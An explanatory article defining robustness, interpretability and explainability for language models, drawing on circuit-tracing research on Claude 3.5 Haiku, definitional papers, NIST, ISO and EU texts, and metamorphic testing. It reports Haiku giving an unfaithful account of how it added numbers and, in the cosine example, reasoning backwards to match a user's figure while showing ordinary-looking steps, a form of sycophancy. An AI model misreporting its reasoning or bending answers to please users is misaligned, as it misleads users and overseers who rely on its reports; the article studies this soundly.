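# Robustness, interpretability and explainability of large language models: what each means and how they relate

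## What are the three properties, and why are they not the same thing?

Robustness, interpretability and explainability are three properties people look for in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when the question varies. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand what goes on inside it, and explainable to the extent that someone can put its behaviour into terms a person can follow. All three matter when deciding whether to trust a model, which is probably why people so often use the words interchangeably. But evidence for one property is often not evidence for another.

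### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, single digits or short groups of digits. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model starts with a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. Most current models are variants of the transformer, a design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the standard picture of how they work. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the numbers at each position in the text. Attention blocks move information between positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can depend on a word near its start. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer,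 the model turns the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules by which the layers turn "36+59=" into "95". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account from the maker of the Claude models, admits that the developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

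Anyone who has a large language model's weights can write down every multiplication in it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that this complete mathematical description would be useless as an explanation of why the model behaves as it does in a specific context. A record of inputs and outputs doesn't explain the behavior either, because a person and a model can pass the same test by different means. Millière and Buckner discuss one researcher's finding that OpenAI's GPT-3 was comparable to nine-year-old children on stories about characters with false beliefs. When another researcher made small changes to the stories, the model's performance dropped. The drop is evidence against the idea that the model had a child's grasp of other minds, but it doesn't show what the model was doing instead.

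The three properties concern different things. Robustness concerns the model's behaviour, which is the pattern of outputs that follow from inputs. Interpretability concerns the mechanism, which is the set of internal parts and causal steps that turn inputs into outputs. Explainability concerns the account, which is whatever a person hears or reads about why the model did what it did.

### The sum 36 + 59

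*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The main example was 36 + 59.

Robustness concerns a model's behaviour. The correct answer to 36 + 59 is 95. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum, and a model whose answer stays the same is invariant under the swap. Raising 36 to 37 increases the sum to 96, and a model whose output changes to match is equivariant under that change. A robust adder needs both invariance and equivariance, because a program that always printed 95 would pass the swap test but fail as soon as either number went up by one.

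Passing both tests on small numbers would still leave most additions unexamined. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell far below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most of the models were already making a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Usually the model had either misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a borderline carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. The carrying errors were roughly independent of one another. If each borderline carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so at p = 1 per cent, fifty such carries would leave about a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer. GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits digits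 into groups of three, did better when the length was a multiple of three. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a claim that any model is robust at addition still needs to specify which additions it covers.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses parallel paths rather than a memorised table of sums or the column method from school. They describe these paths in terms of features, which are directions in the activations that researchers treat as units because they seem to track a concept. One path handles rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". Together, a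 sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), adds a path whose precision falls between these two.

The features in the middle, which match a pair of inputs to a result, work like entries in a lookup table, and there is a reason why something like them has to exist. A feature becomes active when the total of the contributions reaching it passes a threshold. Write h(a, b) for that total when the numbers are a and b. Because each number contributes separately,

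h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

Suppose a feature meant "the sum is 5" and took its input directly from the two numbers, adding a contribution from each and becoming active when the total passed a threshold. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals would be above the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them would be above the threshold too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore compute the sum directly from the two numbers in a single step, and the lookup features are the intermediate step.

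The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active whichever number comes first, so some of the invariance that the swap test measures in the model's answers also appears in its internal features. The feature is also active in text without a plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, Haiku has to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

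Then the researchers asked Haiku for the sum in one word and, after it answered 95, asked briefly how it had got there. Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. When they traced the answer again within this longer conversation, they found the same set of features as before. Haiku's reply gives a correct way to add 36 and 59, and most readers would accept it, but it does not match what they found it had done.

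Such a reply is a self-explanation, a model's own account of why it gave an output. This one is plausible, meaning that it satisfies a human reader, but it seems to lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the output. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do sums through direct adjustment of its weights, and nothing forces the two to agree. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that nothing forces agreement when the model is used either, because the explanation comes from a further run of the model, conditioned on an existing answer, and that run need not involve whatever produced the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes up the open question of whether training can close this gap.

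### How the researchers traced the sum, and what they could not see

A model's own neurons are poor units for this kind of work because a single neuron tends to serve many unrelated functions. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, of which only a couple of hundred are active at any one token. Replacing the original neurons with these features gave them a more readable stand-in for Haiku, called the replacement model. For a single prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. These contributions form an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The team pruned the graph to its most influential parts, grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups with descriptions such as "the sum ends in 5".

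A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team used interventions, which change an internal quantity to see what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner explain that this step matters because reading information off a model's activations shows that the information is there, not that the model uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

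Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in Haiku itself. The last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model's answer became 98. Suppressing the rough-size features on either input did not affect the last-digit path. These experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for any detailed explanation of a particular wrong digit. The team warns against reading too much into the wrong answers. The 98 would make sense if the model had added the surviving 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

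The method has large blind spots. It takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the option 1945, but did not show how the model had chosen that option. The researchers found features that seem to mark an option as correct only after further investigation. The graph also omits inactive features, even where their inactivity matters. The stand-in fails to reproduce some of Haiku's activations, and the graph represents the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The labels given to features can also be wrong. Addition is unusual in that the researchers could chart each feature over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the charts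 showed that they had mislabeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as one meaning "the sum ends in 5".

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Anthropic estimates that it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits found on a prompt of a few dozen words.

The claim that Haiku adds using parallel paths is fairly secure because it rests on interventions in Haiku itself. The evidence that nothing in Haiku carries a 1 is weaker, because it comes from a partial map that could have missed such a mechanism. Work on other models lends some support to the parallel picture but doesn't match it exactly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies, across a wide range of models, separate groups of neurons that work in parallel and independently on each digit position of the result,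 whereas the Haiku study found a split between rough size and last digit. Researchers don't yet agree on a single account of how language models add.

### Working definitions

**Robustness** is the degree to which a model's behaviour stays correct when its input varies in a particular way, which any claim of robustness must specify. Some variations, such as a typo or a paraphrase, preserve the input's meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. Others, such as raising a number from 36 to 37, change the correct answer, so the model's output must change to match.

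**Interpretability** is how well a person can understand the internal mechanism that produces a model's outputs. Haiku's addition is partly interpretable to specialists who have the right tools and a few hours. Much of that understanding takes the form of a circuit, a set of connected model parts that researchers think performs a particular task.

**Explainability** is the degree to which someone can present a model's behaviour to a person in human terms. The account can come from the model's own reply or from a researcher using an attribution graph. "One path estimates the size and another fixes the last digit" is also an explanation, and a more faithful one than Haiku's reply about carrying. This definition does not require an explanation to be faithful, although one could argue that a false account explains nothing. Keeping explainability, plausibility and faithfulness separate makes it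 easier to describe Haiku's reply, which reads well but misreports how the model did the addition.

These definitions are one convention among several. Researchers and official bodies define the terms differently, and some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

On this usage, a model can have one of the properties without another. Haiku could add 36 and 59 correctly before anyone had traced how it did so. A textbook account of carrying would read just as well if it accompanied a wrong sum. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a mechanism behind unreliable behaviour. They gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and included an answer that the user claimed to have found by hand. The graph showed Haiku working backwards from the user's figure to an intermediate value that would produce it, and interventions largely supported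 this reading. Haiku's written steps, however, looked like an ordinary calculation. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Haiku's answer changed to match, although the cosine was still the same.

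## How do researchers and official bodies use these words?

Researchers and official bodies differ slightly over what robustness means and much more over interpretability and explainability, where two texts can use either word in nearly opposite senses. Anyone applying a finding or a legal duty from one text to another first has to check what the word meant in the original.

### Four papers that later authors cite

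By the mid-2010s, papers often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked whether researchers agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or whether the term was ill-defined and claims about it were only quasi-scientific. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes, and they used the word for different properties.

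Lipton sorted these properties into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. A strict version requires that a person can grasp the whole model at once, while a looser one requires only that they can grasp its parts. Post-hoc interpretability concerns other information users can get from a trained model, such as a sentence about a prediction or a similar past case. A system can have either property without the other. Humans, for example, have post-hoc interpretability without transparency. Their explanations of their own decisions are often useful but are unlikely to describe the algorithms by which their brains work.

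Lipton also asked why people want interpretations. Models are usually tested by comparing their predictions with the right answers, so people who still ask for an interpretation must want something that the score doesn't measure. One model Lipton discusses predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was true in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Lipton classes this as a problem of transferability, which is whether a model still works when conditions change. Transferability is close to robustness, so a person who asks for an interpretable model may want a robust one.

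Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary definition. They count a system as interpretable if it can explain itself to a person or present itself "in understandable terms". This definition doesn't mention the inside of the model, and it largely overlaps with the working definition of explainability given earlier. It also relies on the word "explain", which they admit remains hard to define formally. They propose that researchers first test which explanations help people with which tasks, then build definitions from the results.

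Doshi-Velez and Kim treat robustness as separate from interpretability. They consider an algorithm robust if it reaches a certain level of performance when its parameters or inputs vary. They think interpretability can help a person judge whether a system is robust when nobody can write a complete test.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explainability as the same thing. Miller's main distinction is between this property and the act of explaining, which is only one way to help an observer understand a decision and may be unnecessary when a system's decisions are easy to follow.

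The survey also found that people rarely want a complete list of causes. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they pick one or two causes out of many. By that standard, a full list of the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku while it adds 36 and 59 would be a poor explanation, even if accurate. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 looks like a justification in this sense, because it shows that 95 is the right answer but leaves out how Haiku arrived at it.

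Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of black boxes. An interpretable model has a constrained form that people can follow from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules. An explanation, in the sense Rudin thinks most common, is a second model built afterwards to imitate a black box. A black box can be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Even a three-line formula would count as a black box if the company that sold it refused to publish it.

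Rudin worries that people mistake the second model's reasons for those of the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the output of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that the US justice system uses to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The simple model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race can help reproduce the predictions of a tool that never uses it. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

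Most research on large language models falls on what Rudin regards as the wrong side of this division. Nobody can follow such a model from the start, so people can only learn how it works afterwards. Rudin would say that the Anthropic team's stand-in for Haiku explains a black box, while the team calls its work interpretability. Rudin's warning applies whichever name is used, so it matters that the team also intervened in Haiku itself.

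### Does explainability depend on interpretability?

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, finds three positions on how interpretability and explainability relate. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability. Others reverse this and hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, although an interpretable model may fail to give a valid explanation. The rest use the words interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature for its variety, so the review can't show how common each position is.

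Taken literally, the view that interpretability is a precondition of explainability and its supposed reverse both imply that every explainable model is interpretable. They disagree about whether every interpretable model is explainable. Zhong describes supporters of the precondition view as believing that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Supporters of the reverse view deny this because they require explanations to meet a further standard, often a causal one.

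In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review written for physicists, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) combine parts of both. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. On these definitions, interpretability without explainability is fairly common. For example, a physicist can inspect the patterns that a layer of an image network has learned and still be unable to relate them to anything physical. They write that models with explainability but no interpretability generally do not exist, because a person has to identify something in the model before relating it to physics.

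The claim is hard to test because Gambhir and colleagues accept very partial interpretations. They describe AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as extremely difficult to interpret. Its predictions still make biochemical sense, because its design uses the tendency of parts of a protein that lie close together to have correlated histories of mutation. Gambhir and colleagues argue that anyone who can point this out has already interpreted some of AlphaFold's structure. By that reasoning, any successful explanation would prove that someone had interpreted the model a little.

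Gambhir and colleagues would presumably not count Haiku's description of carrying the 1 as evidence of explainability, because it doesn't relate any finding about the model to anything else. It does count under the working definition given earlier. The dispute over preconditions is therefore partly about whether someone can explain a model's behaviour without having looked inside it.

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish interpretability from explainability, then use the words interchangeably for the rest of their survey, "as is commonly practiced". They call a model interpretable if its design makes clear how it makes predictions, and explainable if it, or a stand-in for it, can describe explicitly what informs its decisions. They also say that nobody disputes the rough notion of what the words mean, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions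 above.

Zhong proposes separating interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. An analyst interprets the evidence about a model and then explains it to someone else, who must interpret the explanation. The distinction allows for a failure that the other definitions tend to obscure, in which the analyst understands the model and explains it accurately but the listener misunderstands the explanation.

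### What practitioners say

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people in companies and universities who had worked on explaining language-processing systems. Ten of the 15 said interpretability was about understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output. Ten said explainability was about a model's outputs and decisions, and one interviewee added that this held "regardless of the model's inner workings and process".

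Seven of the 15 interviewees said that the words were interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to the model's internals, so at least two people held both views. The category of internals was loose. One interviewee included how a model's weights are updated, which concerns how training produced the mechanism rather than what the mechanism does.

Dhaini and colleagues report that interviewees from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics did. Most participants wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers to the field. The rest of the paper uses "explainability" to mean both interpretability and explainability.

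The sample is too small to give reliable proportions for the field. The team approached 94 people, some of them existing contacts, and most did not take part. The interviews ended in September 2024. Most of the projects the interviewees described involved classifying text, such as detecting hate speech, rather than generating it. The study is better evidence that the confusion exists among people who work with these methods than of how many share any one view.

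### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Some researchers call their work mechanistic interpretability, but "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that it has four meanings, two that describe a kind of research and two that describe a community of researchers.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that help turn its input into its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, parts of a model's attention. When a model reads "ABABA", these heads attend to the token that followed an earlier "A", which lets the model predict "B". Tests that only compare inputs with outputs don't qualify, and neither do studies that only find a correlation between an activation and a concept. Some researchers want a stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. Identifying induction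 heads would not be enough to meet it, because researchers would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier tokens to its prediction.

In the broad technical sense, any study that describes a model's weights or activations is mechanistic. The study that traced how Haiku adds numbers also meets the narrow technical standard because it included interventions, but it did not establish a complete causal path.

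The cultural senses come from the history of the term. Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in 2020, in articles by OpenAI researchers about image recognition. The dominant interpretability method there was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter to a classification. Other researchers were starting to distrust saliency maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from them. The approach was new in computer vision, but by the time researchers applied it to language models, others had been studying the internals of such models since at least 2016, with similar aims and many of the same methods.

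Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, or even in machine learning. Often they joined because they feared that language models could threaten human existence and hoped that understanding the models better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many established researchers never saw them. When they began to publish at academic conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. "Mechanistic" came to mean work from the newer community, whatever methods that work used. For example, one popular guide from 2022 classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique.

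Funding and students went to the newer community, and the older one increasingly adopted its label. In the broadest of the four senses, "mechanistic interpretability" now covers all research on the interpretability of AI systems, especially language models. A paper with the term in its title therefore may not contain causal evidence.

### What official bodies mean

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) differs most sharply from researchers in how it uses these terms. Its AI Risk Management Framework, which offers organisations voluntary guidance, defines them in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). There, explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability refers to "the meaning of AI systems' output", given the system's purpose.

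NIST also distinguishes three terms by the question each can answer. Transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means to the user. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, assigns "how" and "why" the other way round. It uses interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision.

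In an April 2021 report, NIST (2021) argued that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements, drawing on psychology experiments about how people interpret and comprehend information, especially numbers. That October, in a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) linked explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. For example, if a lender's software gives an applicant a credit score of 640, a loan officer who knows what that score implies for the loan can interpret it in NIST's sense without knowing how the software produced it.

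NIST has announced it is revising the framework, so the definitions may change. For now, a company that must demonstrate "interpretability" could reasonably produce either a study of its model's circuits or a guide to reading the model's output, depending on which definition it follows.

The International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) 2022 vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, describes explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. This is closer to what the interviewees meant than to NIST's wording, because a list of important factors doesn't have to describe a mechanism. A separate ISO specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers explainability and interpretability together.

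The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not list interpretability or explainability among its defined terms. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is close to NIST's sense of interpretability, since it concerns the output and the person reading it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could give such an explanation without knowing anything about the circuits in its model.

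Ramachandram and colleagues observe that many regulations call for transparency but few define a sufficient explanation. Industry experts told Dhaini and colleagues that they had trouble working out what the AI Act requires of them. In 2016, when the EU was considering an earlier right to explanation, Lipton pointed out that nobody had said how to prove that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

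The official texts agree more closely on robustness. NIST, following another ISO document, defines it as the ability to maintain a "level of performance under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC 22989 says "any circumstances", which is a much stricter requirement. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. NIST adds that a robust system should limit the harm it does to people in settings its makers did not expect.

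Read literally, NIST's definition would count a program as robust if it got 40 per cent of sums right however long the numbers were, because it would be maintaining its level of performance. The same program would not be robust under a definition that requires its answers to stay correct. None of these general definitions specifies which variations a system has to withstand, so a tester still has to choose them.

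| Source | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present something in understandable terms | No formal definition |
| Miller | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision | Explainability is the same thing; explanation is one way to achieve it |
| Rudin | A constrained model form that suits the domain | In common usage, a second model that imitates a black box |
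| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding or approximating a model's inner workings | Connecting that understanding to scientific knowledge |
| Zhong | How far an observer can derive a meaningful understanding | The capacity to construct and communicate an account |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | How the model functions internally | Why it made a particular decision |
| NIST | What the output means in context | A representation of the mechanisms |

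### Should anyone fix the words?

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for firmer definitions by pointing to fairness and privacy, where formal definitions allowed rigorous research to flourish. Without similar definitions of interpretability, researchers struggle even to compare methods. One model might rely on very few input features and another on very few typical examples, and there is no agreed way to measure which is more interpretable. Loose terms can also mislead people outside research. In the case of COMPAS, a court could mistake a statistical summary for a description of how the tool works.

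Rudin nevertheless holds that "there can never be a single definition" of interpretability, because what helps people understand a model depends on the domain. Using only a few variables often makes a model easier to follow when the data are in a table of meaningful quantities, but it does not help in other domains. Gambhir and colleagues likewise regard interpretability and explainability as concepts that users define for their own problems. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect users' needs to vary with the time available, since a decision at a hospital bedside has to be quick, while a scientist may have days to study a model's output.

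These arguments are about the standard a model has to meet, and people who disagree about that can still agree on what the standard measures. A doctor and a physicist can both use "interpretability" to mean understanding a mechanism but disagree about how much of it they need to understand. Rudin's objection that an approximation of a model's predictions is not an explanation of the model relies on a fixed meaning of this kind.

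Standard definitions are hard to enforce. Researchers who work on causal methods have proposed a strict meaning for "mechanistic", but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that few others have adopted it. Even if researchers agreed to reserve "interpretability" for mechanisms, their usage would conflict with NIST's framework, which uses "explainability" for that.

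## What does it mean for a language model to be robust?

A tester who has chosen which variations a model must withstand must also state whether and how the output should change in response to each. The two possibilities, invariance and equivariance, have exact mathematical definitions that fit arithmetic well but ordinary text less well.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a model, x an input and g a change to the input. The model is invariant under g if, for every x,

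f(g(x)) = f(x).

It is equivariant under g if there is a matching change to the output, g', such that, for every x,

f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).

Invariance is the special case in which g' does nothing.

Mathematicians usually state these definitions for a group of transformations. A set of transformations is a group if it includes the one that changes nothing, if applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single member of the set, and if every member has an inverse that undoes it. Swapping the two numbers in a sum gives a group with two members, "swap" and "do nothing", because a second swap undoes the first. Addition is invariant under this group. Adding a whole number k to the first number gives a larger group, in which adding −k is the inverse. Addition is equivariant under this group because adding k to the first number adds k to the sum. The output changes must combine in the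 same way as the input changes, so raising the first number by 2 and then by 3 must raise the sum by 5.

A function that is exactly invariant under a set of small changes is also invariant under any larger change made up of them. If f is invariant under both g and h, then f(g(h(x))) = f(h(x)) = f(x), so f is also invariant under h followed by g. For example, if swapping neighbouring items in a list never changes a function's output, then no reordering changes it, because a series of such swaps can produce any order.

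Designers of image networks often built symmetries of this kind into the architecture, so that shifting a picture sideways shifted the network's internal response by the same amount. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that developers of language models now choose architectures mainly for scale and efficiency, and rely on training data to teach the model which changes matter. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that a reworded question will get the same answer.

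### What happens when the input is text

A question can be paraphrased in many ways, and paraphrasing the result again rarely restores the original words. Other edits, such as putting a prompt into lower case, have only one possible result but can't be reliably undone, since nobody can tell from "us" alone whether the writer meant the pronoun or the country. Typos can also destroy information. In tests reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a misspelling tool changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

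For text, then, people generally give up the group and keep only a relation, "means the same as". A model is invariant if it gives equivalent answers to any two prompts that stand in this relation. Someone has to judge which prompts mean the same, and the judgement depends on the task. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing one word with a near-synonym is usually harmless in question answering. When the task is to rate how positive a review is, changing "great" to "superb" may raise the correct rating. A series of small acceptable changes also no longer guarantees an acceptable large one, because in a long chain of paraphrases each can be close enough to the last while the final one means something different from the first.

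In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. This is narrower than the everyday idea of sameness of meaning, but people can check it. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the riskier kinds of edit, and it found only five that had lost something essential, typically because the edit had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". Three human annotators checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgements matched theirs 94 per cent of the time.

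Deciding whether two outputs are the same takes judgement as well, since "95" and "The answer is ninety-five" should count as equal. Because a language model draws its tokens at random, f(x) is strictly speaking a probability distribution over answers, and invariance means that this distribution doesn't change. Most testers, however, compare only one answer per prompt. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 95 per cent of the time, however the user words it. Two independent answers will agree with probability 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.905, so a tester would record a disagreement in about 9.5 per cent of comparisons even though the wording had no effect.

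### Relations instead of transformations

Pres and colleagues offer a more general form that suits text better. Let R be a relation between two inputs and S a relation between two outputs. The requirement is that whenever R holds between the inputs, S must hold between the model's outputs. They score each pair with

φ = 1[R(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) → S(y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>)] − 1,

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A pair that meets the requirement scores 0 and a pair that breaks it scores −1. Inputs that have nothing to do with each other score 0 automatically. If R says that x<sub>2</sub> = g(x<sub>1</sub>) and S says that y<sub>2</sub> = y<sub>1</sub>, the formula gives ordinary invariance. Changing S to y<sub>2</sub> = g'(y<sub>1</sub>) gives equivariance. R and S can also be looser relations that no transformation describes, and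 Pres and colleagues extend the approach as far as the consistency between a model and its self-descriptions.

Their main example of failed invariance is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. R holds between two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds between two answers that mean the same thing. Claude 3.5 Haiku violated this requirement when its answer to the cosine problem changed to match whatever figure the user had supplied. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so someone can see the fault only by comparing replies to different users.

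A test that checks whether a model's answer stays the same when a user adds a remark should exclude remarks that bear on the answer. A user who mentions a love of horror films should get different recommendations from one who hates them. A user who reports having measured something has supplied evidence, which the model should take into account. The test's author must decide which remarks are irrelevant, just as they must decide which paraphrases keep the original meaning.

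Pres and colleagues treat factual consistency as a form of equivariance. In their hypothetical example, a model trained to accept the new fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject statements that contradict it, such as one that places the Meiji era in Japan's feudal period. Here R holds between two statements that contradict each other, and S holds between two verdicts that contradict each other. The comparison with equivariance is closest for plain negation. Adding "it is not the case that" to a statement should swap the verdict between true and false, and adding it twice should restore the original verdict. Negation therefore has the same two-member structure as swapping the numbers in a sum.

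The rule as written is too strict for other contradictions. "The car is red" and "the car is blue" contradict each other, but both are false if the car is green, and the rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both. It should apply only when the model has accepted one of the two statements. The Meiji example meets this condition, but the formula doesn't include it.

### Testing without an answer key

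Software engineers have used requirements of this form since 1998, under the name metamorphic testing, to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, a tester may not know the square of 7,919, but a program that gives different squares for 7,919 and −7,919 has a fault. Engineers call the rule a metamorphic relation. It consists of an input relation and an output relation that must follow from it, as in the formula of Pres and colleagues.

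Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers on language processing. The most common output relation requires the two answers to be equivalent, and the next most common requires them to differ. In one of their own tests, GPT-4 correctly judged that a text left open whether a man was performing, but after a paraphrase it judged that he was. The software could flag the mismatch without being given the correct answer.

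They then tried 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a smaller open model called Hermes 2, all of them old by now. In more than 560,000 tests, the models violated the relation 18 per cent of the time on average. But when the researchers read a sample of more than 900 violations, they judged only 62 per cent to be real faults. The most common cause of a false alarm was an automatic edit that had changed the text too much or too little. When the researchers repeated every failed test, 28 per cent failed in all ten runs and nearly 40 per cent failed in half or fewer, so many violations depended partly on chance.

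CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought similar ideas to people who build language systems. Its invariance tests make a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city's name with another in a message about an airline, and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Its directional tests make a change that should push the output a certain way. For instance, adding an insult to the end of a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. A directional test requires less than equivariance because it specifies which way the score may move but not how far, so it is useful when nobody can say exactly what the new score should be. CheckList also includes simple questions with known answers, which catch a model that is consistently wrong.

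### Why invariance alone is not robustness

A model is too invariant if it ignores a difference that changes the correct answer. Suppose one patient asks which of four medicines is safe to take during pregnancy, and another asks which is not safe. A model that overlooks the word "not" will name the same medicine to both. Its answer might stay the same under every paraphrase, typo and change of layout, but it would still give one of the two patients dangerous advice.

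Tests that check only for consistency can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by using data with known answers. In about 27 per cent of their tests, the model satisfied the metamorphic relation even though its answer to the original question was wrong. Pres and colleagues face the same problem in their proposal to train models for consistency, so they keep the ordinary training objective as well to rule out trivial solutions, such as a program that always prints 95.

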